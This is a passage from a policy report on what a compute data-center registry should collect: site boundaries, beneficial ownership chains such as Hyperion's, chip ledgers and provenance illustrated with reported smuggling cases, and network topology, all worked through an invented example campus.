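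Two operators may also share a building. For example, one company might run five halls of Building B and another the remaining three. Under AB 1577, each set of halls might count as a data center because it is "part of a facility", and both companies would then have to file. But if the whole building is the facility, neither company has to file, because neither oversees all of it. A registry could make the building's owner responsible for the site fields and have each operator report its own halls under the same site number.

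Neighboring buildings are harder to classify because the answer depends on the registry's purpose. If unrelated companies owned Buildings A and B and shared only a substation, a grid planner might want to treat the buildings as one load, since a single fault could disconnect both. The definition in NERC's 2025 alert on large loads, in Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, covers an "aggregation of facilities at a single site" and has no ownership test. Officials trying to find out who can train a large model would want two entries, unless the companies had a common parent or had connected their clusters. The simplest solution is to register two sites and require each operator to name the other site and the shared equipment.

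Some operators put their halls in shipping containers, which they can move by truck. NERC's phrase "structures, or installations" seems broad enough to cover them, but a container may not stay at one site. Each container should therefore have a permanent number and be listed as a hall at the site where it is plugged in. When it moves, the old site's operator would report its departure and the new site's operator would report its arrival. If only the new operator reported, the registry would count the container's 2,520 chips twice, and if only the old one did, it would omit them. A container that was the only hall at its new site would draw about 6 MW, too little for AB 1577 to apply, so its new operator should have to report it whatever the site's size.

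A developer can also run two distant campuses as one cluster. They should still count as two sites, since each has its own grid connection and emergency contact, but their declarations should share a cluster number. Each operator would count only the chips at its own location. If the example campus were run as one cluster with a second campus of 30,000 chips, and both operators reported the combined 80,400, the registry's total would be 160,800.

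### The example campus on the form

The location, dates and parcel numbers below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registry number | Assigned at first filing; the same for both buildings |
| Coordinates | Building A: 41.5000° N, 99.5000° W; Building B: 41.5000° N, 99.4970° W; outline attached |
| Land parcels | 017-204 and 017-205, adjoining |
| Buildings and halls | A: halls 1–12; B: halls 13–20; 35 racks in each hall |
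| Construction stage | Both buildings running |
| First power | A: March 2025; B: January 2026 |
| Planned expansions | None approved; space for a third building on parcel 017-205 |
| Movable halls | None |
| Linked sites | None |
| Filing party | The data center company that runs both buildings |
| Signatory | Its chief operating officer |
| Contact at all hours | Site control room, with a backup number |

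The tenant in Building A might also file a declaration, believing that its 30,240 chips make it an operator. The registry would then show 80,640 chips on a campus that has 50,400. The parcel and hall numbers would reveal the duplicate, but the building names might not, because the tenant could use a different name for the building. If the landlord and the tenant each assumed that the other had filed, neither would file. A registrar could catch this omission by comparing the registry with utilities' lists of large customers.

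A national registry that copied AB 1577 would omit government supercomputers, because the law exempts publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research facilities. It might also lack addresses and contacts for sites already running when the law takes effect. The annual energy reports will cover those sites (Mondaq, 2026), but the address and contact fields fall due on energization or after a change to information already filed. If the example campus were in California, it would have received power before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and on a literal reading it might never owe those fields. The Energy Commission can presumably close that gap when it designs the process. A national registry could avoid it by setting a date by which every running site must file in full.

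## Naming the owners and those in control

The company that files for a site may have little control over the site's future. The example campus's landlord, operator and tenants each have their own owners, and some have lenders who can take over if a loan goes unpaid. If the form had a single box for the owner, the operator would probably enter the landlord, who may have no control over the chips.

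### Who owns Hyperion

Hyperion, a data center campus under construction in Louisiana, shows how much ownership and control can differ. Meta (2025) announced in October that a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would develop and own the campus. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. The partners expect to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. That list doesn't include chips, so the chips may have a different owner.

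Meta has a much larger role than most 20% shareholders. It manages the construction and the property, and it will lease the entire campus, initially for four years with options to extend. It may also owe the venture a payment, up to a cap, if it ends or does not renew a lease during the first 16 years. A register limited to holders of more than 25% would include Blue Owl's funds but not Meta.

Most of the money came from lenders. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, Beignet Investor LLC issued $27.3 billion of debt for the 2.064-gigawatt campus, about 17 times the size of the example campus. Beignet is a special-purpose company, one that exists only for this project. Arroyo and Benitez of Bloomberg put the equity at about $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of the total. BlackRock alone bought more than $3 billion of the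 bonds, Fortune (2025) reports, and the arrangement keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet.

Published accounts disagree about what Beignet is. Fortune uses the name for the joint venture itself. *Study*, by the investment newsletter findvalue23, does the same, and adds that Beignet will own Laidley, the company that will own the finished campus. But S&P refers to Beignet's "partnership with Meta", which suggests that Beignet belongs to Blue Owl's side. Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised Morgan Stanley on the bonds, likewise describes Blue Owl's funds as raising money to invest in the venture. This second version seems more likely, but if the first is right, Meta owns a fifth of the borrower. If outsiders can't settle this for one of the most heavily reported deals of its kind, a registry should ask for a chart of the companies involved.

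The chart should include the lenders, because control of a site could change without anyone selling a share. Lenders to a single project usually take a claim on its assets or on the borrower's shares. They often also have step-in rights, which let them run the project after a default or choose someone else to run it. Meta's announcement does not describe what Hyperion's bondholders could do. A leasing firm can normally repossess its chips if the payments stop, and a guarantor that pays off a loan often acquires the lender's rights.

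### Two tests for a beneficial owner

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, directly or through other entities. Laws generally use two tests. The first is ownership, often of more than 25% of the shares or votes. The second is control by other means, such as the right to appoint most of the board, a veto over the budget or a contractual right to the final say.

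The ownership test can fail badly when there are several companies in the chain. Suppose a holding company owns 60% of the data center company on the example campus, and the operator's two founders own 20% each. A foreign state's investment fund owns 40% of the holding company, and three pension funds own 20% each. Multiplying along the chain gives the state fund's share of the operator:

40% × 60% = 24%.

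Each pension fund has 20% × 60%, or 12%. With a line at 25%, the operator has no beneficial owner at all.

But suppose a shareholders' agreement lets the state fund appoint three of the holding company's five directors. That majority decides how the holding company votes its 60% stake, which is enough to choose the operator's board. The state fund therefore controls the operator while receiving only 24% of its profits. Longer chains widen the gap between control and share of profits. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another, which in turn owns 51% of the operator, can control the operator while receiving about 13% of its profits.

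UK law avoids this problem by not multiplying. If the holding company is foreign, a person who has a majority stake in it counts as holding all of its 60%, and the right to appoint most of its board is one form of majority stake. (A UK holding company would normally appear on the register itself, with its own entry naming those above it.)

Australian law instead applies a low threshold at every link in the ownership chain. A company or person with at least 10% of an entity counts as able to influence or control it. The act (Australian Government, 2025) gives the example of a company that owns 10% of a second company, which owns 10% of an interest holder. The interest holder has to report both companies, although the first owns only 1% of it when the two stakes are multiplied.

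The Australian rule would require the operator to name the state fund even without the shareholders' agreement. It would also require the operator to name all three pension funds and both founders, so an official would have six names and no idea which of them was in charge. The form therefore needs to ask about votes and board seats separately.

### What the operator would report

The entries below continue the example, on the assumption that the smallest tenant leases its chips and a bank has lent the operator money.

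| Field | Entry for the example campus |
|---|---|
| Owner of land and buildings | Investment fund, with its own ownership chain attached |
| Owners of chips | Two tenants own 42,840; a leasing firm owns the other 7,560 and can repossess them |
| Owners of the operator | Holding company 60%, two founders 20% each |
| Owners of the holding company | State fund 40%, three pension funds 20% each |
| People or states at the top | One foreign state, the two founders and the pension funds' trustees |
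| Votes and vetoes | One vote per share; the state fund can veto new borrowing |
| Board appointments | State fund appoints three of the holding company's five directors; holding company appoints three of the operator's five |
| Debt with step-in rights | Bank can replace the operator's managers 60 days after a missed payment |
| Foreign government stakes | 24% by multiplication; control of the 60% stake through the board |
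| Remote access from abroad | The holding company's engineers can log in to the cooling controls |
| Foreign laws | Home country's law on government access to data applies to the holding company |

The operator would already have much of this in its share register, shareholders' agreement and loan contract. It should attach the relevant pages, because a summary could leave out the clause that matters. It may not know who is behind the landlord or the leasing firm, so each of those would have to sign for its own part, as the tenants do for their equipment. (The tenants' own shareholders belong with the entries on tenants.)

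Remote access needs its own field because it has little to do with ownership. A contractor with no shares could shut off the cooling from abroad, and the chips would soon have to stop. Australia asks interest holders whether anyone they have appointed to an asset's governing body can directly access its essential networks or systems. A compute registry should also ask which outside organizations have administrator rights, to which systems and from which countries.

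It would be more practical to ask operators where each company in the chain is headquartered and incorporated than to ask which foreign laws bind them. Operators can't be expected to know every such law, and a secrecy order might forbid them to mention a specific demand. Government lawyers could use those locations to work out which laws apply, and the operator would add any it knows about, as in the last row of the table.

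### How many data centers have foreign operators

A government can usually regulate data centers on its own territory, and it can also give orders to its own companies abroad. The US and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often governments could use this second power over data centers outside the United States.

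Researchers started in 2024 by asking an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or national clouds. They reviewed the results by hand and searched again where the tool returned nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed their number of chips, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

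| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies therefore operate a minority of the projects but about half the value. Their share of the value is very uncertain, and would be 84% if they also operated all of the unattributed value in the last row. Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, which seems to be the sum of the US and Chinese figures. But the Chinese figure includes companies operating inside China, so the foreign share of the identified value should be somewhat lower.

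The sample has other weaknesses. Richardson and colleagues warn that some countries, China in particular, disclose little about their projects. The search was also for "sovereign" projects, so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centers that aren't described that way.

The researchers combine the 48% with another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and calculate that US law could reach about 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). They call this a rough estimate of legal claims. Whether a claim gives a government real control depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

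Operators would declare their name and headquarters, which the researchers could not find for more than half of the projects. This would not be enough to identify foreign control, though. The operator of the example campus could have its headquarters in the host country, and so count as domestic, even though a foreign state chooses most of its holding company's board.

### Australia's register

Australia already collects most of these ownership fields for critical infrastructure, including some data storage and processing facilities. The Department of Home Affairs' *Registering a Critical Infrastructure Asset* (2025) explains who has to file. The "responsible entity", usually the owner or operator, gives operational information, which covers the asset's location, the area it serves, who operates it and under what arrangements, and the chief executive's name and citizenship. Each "direct interest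 holder" separately gives interest and control information, including its identity, its stake, its powers over the asset, and the same details for everyone above it in the chain.

A direct interest holder is anyone who, together with associates, holds at least 10% of the asset, or whose interest gives them influence or control over it. The act defines influence broadly, covering voting and veto rights, the power to appoint directors or key staff, and a say in the business plan or in major spending, contracts and loans. Meta's 20% stake in Hyperion would exceed the 10% threshold, and its role in running the campus might well meet the test of influence or control too.

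Making interest holders file for themselves avoids relying on operators, who often can't make their investors explain who owns them. Both kinds of filer must report changes within 30 days and can face civil penalties if they don't. The register is closed to the public.

The act's exemption for lenders leaves a serious gap. It covers a lender that holds an interest purely as security for a loan, which is sensible while the borrower is paying. But it continues after the lender enforces its security, and it also covers a receiver the lender appoints. If a bank seized the example campus, it would not have to file as a direct interest holder, although a receiver running the site might still appear as its operator. A compute registry should end the exemption on the day the lender takes over.

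The law also covers data centers inconsistently. In a consultation paper from July 2026, the Department of Home Affairs says whether the law applies depends too heavily on who a facility's customers are and what kind of data they store. Two identical facilities could therefore be subject to different duties. The department proposes to cover significant data centers directly, and to require registration from companies that have practical control over an asset, even if they own none of it. It would also move the detailed list of fields from the act into rules, so that officials could change the list without waiting for parliament. A compute registry would benefit from the same flexibility, since the ways of financing data centers change quickly.

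These reforms are not yet law. The consultation has closed, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments*, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *SOCI in space* (2026), a law firm's article, still described the reforms as proposals in late October. Australia has separately tightened its risk-management rules. Since June 10, 2026, they have named foreign ownership, control or influence as a risk, along with offshore and remote access. But Mondaq's *Security Of Critical Infrastructure* shows that the new rules leave out data storage and processing.

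### Company ownership registers

A compute registry would have less to collect if it could copy ownership data from a general company register, which is most realistic in the United Kingdom. Since 2016, most UK companies have had to name the people with significant control over them on a register that anyone can search. A person has significant control if they hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or have other significant influence or control. A separate register, opened in 2022, covers foreign entities that own UK land and could help identify a site's landlord.

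Companies House, the UK registrar, had little power to question what companies filed until a 2023 law gave it that power. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors on November 18, 2025, with a year-long transition for people already on the register.

The European Union has moved away from public access to company ownership data. A 2018 directive required member states to let anyone see who owned a company. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement because it interfered with privacy and data protection more than was strictly necessary. Several countries closed their registers to the public soon after. Under a 2024 directive, authorities keep their access, and others, including journalists and civil-society groups, can see the data if they have a legitimate interest. Member states had until July 10, 2026 to put most of those access rules into national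 law.

US law offers a compute registry the least to copy. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required many companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. It was always a poor fit for data centers because it exempted companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in annual US revenue. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to file, and they did not have to name US owners. Under that rule, a foreign state could own a data center through a Delaware company without FinCEN receiving any report, so a US compute registry would have to collect its own ownership data.

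### How owners stay hidden

The simplest way for an owner to hide is to use a nominee, who holds shares in their own name but follows the owner's instructions. If the state fund paid a local lawyer to hold its 40% of the holding company, the ownership chain on the form would end with the lawyer. A registry could make everyone at the end of a chain sign a statement that they act for nobody else, with a criminal penalty for lying. It should also ask where the money for the shares came from, because few nominees could afford a 40% stake themselves.

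Trusts are harder because they may have no single owner. The trustee holds the shares, other people receive the income, and the person who set up the trust may be able to replace the trustee. The form would need to name all of them. The Australian guidance describes a company that belongs to a trust and owns 40% of a broadcasting network. A holding company owns the trust and is a subsidiary of another company, which has a veto over the first. The company with the 40% stake has to report everyone above it.

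Investors can also split a stake to stay below the threshold. On the example campus, each founder has 20% of the operator, so a 25% test would miss both even if they always voted together. Australia adds up the stakes of relatives, business partners and anyone acting in concert, and its guidance treats two partners with 5% each as holding 10%. Under that rule, the founders would count as a single 40% bloc if they were siblings. The rule still depends on someone admitting to the relationship or officials discovering it.

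Some companies have no owner above the ownership threshold because thousands of investors hold small stakes. EU rules require such companies to name their senior managers instead. A compute registry should list those managers in a separate field, since an official might otherwise mistake a salaried executive for the site's owner.

False filings may be the hardest problem. The UK's identity checks can establish that a named person exists and agreed to be named, but not that the person owns anything. A compute registry would cover far fewer sites than the millions of firms on a company register, so its staff could read the shareholders' agreements and compare the declaration with what the bank learned about the borrower before lending. An independent review of Australia's infrastructure law, delivered in January 2026, raised concerns about weak enforcement, which suggests that staff would also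 need to be willing to act.

### The privacy objection

People who own part of a company may not have chosen a public life, and a list of those behind multibillion-dollar sites could help kidnappers, extortionists and foreign intelligence services. The Luxembourg case shows that courts take this seriously, but the ruling concerned access by the general public. A closed register on the Australian model avoids that problem, although someone could still break into it.

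Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Journalists and competitors can search the UK register and notice when an entry makes no sense, but nobody outside government can do that with Australia's. A compute registry could publish the companies and states in each chain and keep individuals' names confidential. Outsiders could then point out a missing state fund, but they could not expose a nominee, so officials would have to check the individuals.

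The registry could also collect less information about each person. Australia collects the citizenship, country of residence and home address of individual interest holders. Citizenship and country of residence are usually enough to judge which government might put pressure on an owner, and the operator could keep the address on file in case an investigator needed it.

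## Counting the accelerators and documenting their origin

An operator could describe its chips with one number, the site's total operations per second. It could also give a count for each chip model in each hall, or file a list with every chip's serial number and rack position.

| What the operator files | Entry for the example campus | What officials can do with it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
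| Total performance | 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations a second | Compare the site with a legal threshold | How many chips there are, and which |
| Counts by model and hall | 20 lines, each with one hall and 2,520 chips | Compare the count with sales, floor space and power | One chip swapped for another of the same model |
| Serial numbers with rack positions | 50,400 lines | Follow a chip from factory to rack; notice when two sites claim it | False entries, until someone looks in the rack |

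The operator needs to know how many chips of each model the site has to work out the total, so reporting those counts as well adds almost no work. A list of serial numbers takes much more work to maintain because it changes whenever a technician replaces a part.

### Balancing the ledger

Chips arrive in crates, fail, go back to the maker and change owners. An operator could understate its size by leaving out every chip that isn't plugged in, so the form should require a status for every chip. The table shows the example campus after a year in which its tenants replaced some of their equipment.

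| State | Meaning | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | In a rack | 50,400 |
| Spare | On site, outside the racks | 288 |
| Under repair | Away, and due to come back | 72 |
| In transit | On the way to a buyer who has not yet confirmed arrival | 72 |
| **Closing stock** | | **50,832** |
| Sold | The buyer has confirmed arrival | 720 |
| Destroyed or given up | Scrapped, or returned to the maker for good | 288 |
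| **Removals during the year** | | **1,008** |

The ledger has one rule, which is that opening stock plus receipts minus removals equals closing stock. The campus started the year with 50,400 chips and received 1,440, so

50,400 + 1,440 − 1,008 = 50,832.

A seller should keep a chip on its ledger until the buyer confirms that it has arrived. Otherwise, chips stolen in transit would be on nobody's ledger. If the maker replaces a faulty chip instead of repairing it, the operator should record one removal and one receipt, since the new chip has a different serial number.

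This rule catches mistakes more reliably than lies. If someone counts 50,760 chips at the end of the year, a rack is missing. But if a tenant secretly sold 72 chips and bought 72 others, the ledger would still balance. Balancing the ledger separately for each chip model would expose the swap if the models differed, and requiring a document for every receipt and removal would make any swap harder to hide.

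Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose how many GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). An import count alone would not show whether the chips later left the country. Malaysia's trade minister said some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 servers in one case ended up in China, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports. A registry that recorded the receipt of all 130 servers but no removals would still list 130, though at most 56 could have remained if the allegation is true.

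### One figure for different chips

Suppose the campus's 1,440 new chips are a later model that does 5 × 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit operations a second, twice as many as the others. At the end of the year, 1,152 of them are in racks and 288 are spare. To get the site's performance, the operator multiplies the number of installed chips of each model by that model's speed and adds the results:

49,248 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ + 1,152 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 1.29 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

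The racks still hold 50,400 chips, but their capacity has grown by 2.3%. The spares would add another 1.4 × 10¹⁸ to that capacity. The operator should report this amount separately because technicians could install the spares within days.

The result depends heavily on the number format. A chip can process more numbers at once if each has fewer bits, but the calculations are less accurate. Developers train large models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and can often run finished ones in 4-bit. Counting sparsity can double the figure again. The table gives the campus's performance before the new chips arrived, assuming that halving the bits doubles the speed.

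| Number format | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.26 × 10²⁰ | 2.52 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit | 2.52 × 10²⁰ | 5.04 × 10²⁰ |
| 4-bit | 5.04 × 10²⁰ | 1.01 × 10²¹ |

The largest figure for the same machines is eight times the smallest. A company could defensibly put 10²¹ in its press release and 1.26 × 10²⁰ in its declaration.

US export controls mostly avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its dense speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An older chip on the campus scores 40,000 in both 16-bit arithmetic (2,500 × 16) and 8-bit arithmetic (5,000 × 8). If a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts.

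In November 2026 BIS set a TPP threshold for remote access to chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also equals about 300 of the older chips on the campus, which would fill just over four racks.

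Other proposals count in H100s directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. In 16-bit arithmetic, an older chip on the campus is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so seven such chips would exceed the limit. The ratio depends on numerical precision. An H100 has no fast 4-bit mode, so in 4-bit work the same campus chip could replace about five H100s running at 8 bits.

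The simplest solution is for officials to publish one agreed speed for each accelerator model. Operators would report only models and counts, and the registrar would do the multiplication. Officials could later change the number format without asking operators to file again.

### Where the chips came from

A chip's provenance is its documented path from the maker to the rack. Chips from the same order can share one record, so even a large campus might need only a few dozen records.

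| Field | What the operator gives | What it helps officials check |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Designer, model and product code | Whether the product exists and how fast it is |
| Distributor | Every company that bought and resold the chips | Who else has handled them |
| Server builder | Company, factory and server serial numbers | Whether the builder shipped to this site |
| Invoice | Date, quantity, price, buyer and payer | Whether the buyer paid with its own money |
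| Import record | Customs entry number and description of the goods | Whether the chips entered the country under their real name |
| Export licence | Number, permitted user and conditions | Whether the chips may be here, and who may use them |
| Previous site | Registry number and date of departure | Whether the seller took them off its ledger |

BIS already collects much of this for some exports. Under the November rule, chips can go to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if someone files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. They do not have to include serial numbers, so a report on 1,440 chips would not help an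 inspector tell whether a particular chip came from that shipment.

The licence field should include any conditions as well as the licence number, because a foreign data center that starts selling large amounts of computing to a Chinese company may need a licence for chips it has had for years. For new shipments without a licence, the exporter has to warn the recipient that this can happen. A second-hand buyer would need the same warning, and the obvious place for it is a record that follows the chip.

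### The dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and claimed it would use them itself. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

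When the manufacturer's compliance staff came to check in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them dummy servers in a rented warehouse. The staff recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies. That defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A second defendant has pleaded not guilty and the third is still at large, so most of the account remains an allegation.

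Several provenance fields would have looked correct, because the maker and the server builder were real, the orders existed, and the servers did reach Southeast Asia. A count would have matched the number of boxes, and serial numbers read from stickers might have matched too.

The hall and rack position would have been the hardest fields to fill in. The company could have declared the servers as spares, but if each held eight chips, about 16,900 chips would have been in a warehouse, and few buyers leave that much expensive equipment idle for months. If it had declared them as installed, it would have had to name a hall. At about 10 kilowatts per server, that hall would have needed about 21 MW, and a building with that power supply is much harder to fake than a server. A registry in the United States would not have covered the warehouse, so the check only works if the country that receives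 the chips keeps a similar record.

Other smuggling schemes would have failed on different fields of the declaration. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global, a shell company that bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. More than $50 million came from companies and people with ties to China, so the payer's name on the invoices could have exposed the scheme. The company also shipped chips as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", which would not have matched the product codes on the purchase records.

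In a related case, workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels naming SANDKYAN, a nonexistent company, according to EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Any site that later declared the chips honestly, relying on those labels, would have listed a manufacturer that officials could not find.

The buyer may also have no plausible place to put the chips. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes an alleged front company, Janford Realtor. Prosecutors said it had never completed a real estate deal, according to EconoTimes. If sellers had to record the destination site's registry number before shipping a large order, a buyer like Janford would have to invent one. Distributors have no such site, so they would need their own number and a deadline for naming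 the final destination.

### Chips without an ordinary invoice

Some companies design accelerators for their own data centers, as Google does with its TPUs. They don't buy the finished chips on the open market, so there may be no distributor or sales invoice. The research group Convergence Analysis noted before the 2024 US election that most chip designers other than Nvidia and AMD sold cloud access to their chips rather than the chips themselves.

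The record for an in-house chip would have to begin with the factory that made it and the company that packaged it. Both bill the designer, so they know how many units they delivered. They also have a reason to keep records about their customers, because BIS's November rule requires them to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is not "approved" or "authorized" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). If an in-house chip has no public data sheet, the designer should certify its speed in each number format and let officials test a sample.

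Second-hand chips have several invoices, and the current owner may hold only the last one. According to Maruccia, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company tracks sales of older chips on secondary markets and provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The previous-site field would let a registrar check a resale without Nvidia's help, because every receipt of used chips should match a removal from another ledger. If the chips came from abroad, the registrar would have to match the receipt to the customs entry instead.

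On the example campus, a leasing firm owns 7,560 chips that the smallest tenant uses. The tenant should count them, since it knows which racks they are in, and the leasing firm should supply the invoices. If both counted the chips, the site's total at the start of the year would be 57,960 instead of 50,400.

Many chips will be older than the registry, and their owners may have lost the records of their origin or bought them as part of a bankrupt company. The law could let operators list the origin as "unknown" for chips they received before a fixed date, if they explain how they tried to trace it. It should not allow that answer for later deliveries, because smugglers would use it too. Operators would still have to report the correct number of older chips, since every later balance starts from that count. For international agreements, Scher and Thiergart suggest self-reporting and physical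 inspection as one way to establish where chips are at the start. A national registry could establish its opening stock the same way.

A narrow definition of what must be declared can leave out entire data halls. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A site full of accelerators outside those controls might report none. Such declarations may be enough to prevent illegal re-exports, but the totals would be useless for judging who could train a large model.

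### Registering chips at the factory

Operators would have less to report if chipmakers had already registered the chips. Convergence Analysis proposed that US vendors register every high-end chip they make and that owners report each transfer. It argued that the vendor requirement would be easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so officials would deal with only two or three companies. A registry could then send each operator a list of the chips it was supposed to have, for the operator to confirm or correct.

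Transfers are harder to document. US law already requires American companies to report transfers of some goods, such as military equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring reports when one foreign organization sells to another. The US government could threaten to cut off companies that refused, but that would probably annoy its allies. The group also thought BIS would need more money to enforce such a policy.

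Foreign registries would benefit too. Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips so it can enter them in a public registry. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Congress may soon require some of this data. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The act, which is not yet law, would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted periodic inventories at the approved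 destination, or certificates from a US-headquartered company that all its chips were accounted for.

Those inventories would be a good starting point for a serial list, but the act concerns exports, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States. PolicyRisk, which summarizes bills, says one version would let the department keep a record of every covered chip it licensed for export, including its location and end user. The US government could end up with better records of its companies' chips abroad than of those at home.

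### Counts or serial numbers

The main advantage of serial numbers is that they make it hard to declare the same chip twice. Suppose a tenant on the example campus secretly sells ten racks to another domestic site but keeps them on its own ledger. If both sites file only counts, the registry overcounts by 720 chips and nobody can tell which entries are false. If they file serial numbers, a computer would find the duplicates as soon as the buyer filed. Inspectors also need a list of serial numbers to check that a rack contains the chips it should.

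The cost depends on how often the list changes. The campus had 1,440 receipts and 1,008 removals during the year, or nearly seven a day. If each took five minutes to enter by hand, the work would take 204 hours a year. At the $94.94 an hour that the Energy Information Administration assumes for its own survey, that is about $19,400. This amount is over 20 times the agency's estimate for completing that survey, but less than the price of one H100, which cost about $31,000 in 2025 according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Most operators could presumably export the list from their own equipment database for much less.

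Failures could sharply raise the number of changes. In some racks, technicians replace a whole tray when one of its chips fails, so the paperwork can be several times what the failure rate per chip suggests. With four chips to a tray, 72 failures would account for all 288 chips that the campus scrapped or returned for good, or 0.57% of its opening stock. The 0.57% is invented, and a real rate would vary with the chips' model, age, cooling and workload. If 5% of the chips failed in a year, each on a different tray, the campus would have to send away 10,080 chips, a fifth of its stock.

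The risk of exposing trade secrets is a stronger objection than cost. Rack positions would reveal how a company arranges its clusters. Records of removed chips would show which models break most often, information the maker would rather keep from its competitors. If a maker numbered its chips in sequence, someone who stole the serial-number lists from a few sites could estimate how many it had produced.

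A registry could limit these risks by leaving the full list with the operator. The operator would file counts by model and hall, serial numbers only for chips that arrive or leave, and a hash of the full list. The hash is a short code computed from the list, and changing a single character of the list would produce a different code. An inspector could later ask for the list and recompute the hash to check whether the list had changed since the filing. After the first year, the campus's operator would have sent 2,448 serial numbers to the registry and kept the other 49,392 in its own records.

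This would still reveal the secret sale of ten racks, because the buyer would file 720 receipts with no matching removals from the seller. It would not reveal chips smuggled abroad, because foreign buyers would file nothing. A complete government list would not reveal them either until someone went to look for the chips. The counts are enough to judge who can train a large model. A government that also wants to enforce export controls needs the serial numbers to exist and stay unaltered, but it does not need to hold all of them itself.

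## Describing the network

The 50,400 chips on the example campus could all work on one model, or they could be 700 separate racks that share little except a power supply. At theoretical maximum speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the whole campus about nine days and a single rack nearly 18 years. The chip count, serial numbers and invoices would be the same in both cases, so a registry would also have to ask how the operator has connected the chips.

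### The three layers

The first layer of the network is inside the rack. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 GPUs, connected by links called NVLink. Each GPU in the Blackwell generation has 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The newer Vera Rubin generation doubles that to 3.6 terabytes a second, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports.

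The second layer connects the racks to each other through Ethernet or InfiniBand switches. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data centers, reports a bandwidth of 800 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) for each Blackwell GPU. Vera Rubin doubles this figure too, to 1.6 terabits a second (Tbit/s).

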